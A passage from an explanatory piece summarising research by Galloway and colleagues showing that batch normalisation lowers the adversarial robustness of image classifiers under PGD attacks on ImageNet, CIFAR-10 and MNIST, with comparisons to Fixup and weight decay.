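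The pattern also held on ImageNet. Galloway and colleagues tested published VGG networks of four depths, each with and without batch normalisation, and counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. Batch normalisation raised accuracy on clean images by about one point and lowered accuracy under PGD by 8.5 to 11 points.

Other ways of making a network trainable may reduce resistance less. Galloway and colleagues tested a 28-layer wide residual network with Fixup, a method of choosing starting weights that reduces the need for batch normalisation. It had 94.6% clean accuracy and 20.3% under PGD, compared with 95.9% and 14.9% for the version with batch normalisation. They also found that replacing batch normalisation with weight decay removed the relationship between vulnerability and the number of inputs that earlier experiments had reported. Having many inputs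 is therefore not enough to make a trained network fragile. Tanay and Griffin had argued the same for linear models.

Batch normalisation doesn't always make training easier, either. On MNIST, fully connected networks without it could be trained with more layers than networks with it, though they needed 40 passes through the data instead of 10. They also became more resistant to perturbations as they got deeper, the reverse of what happened with the VGG networks on CIFAR-10.
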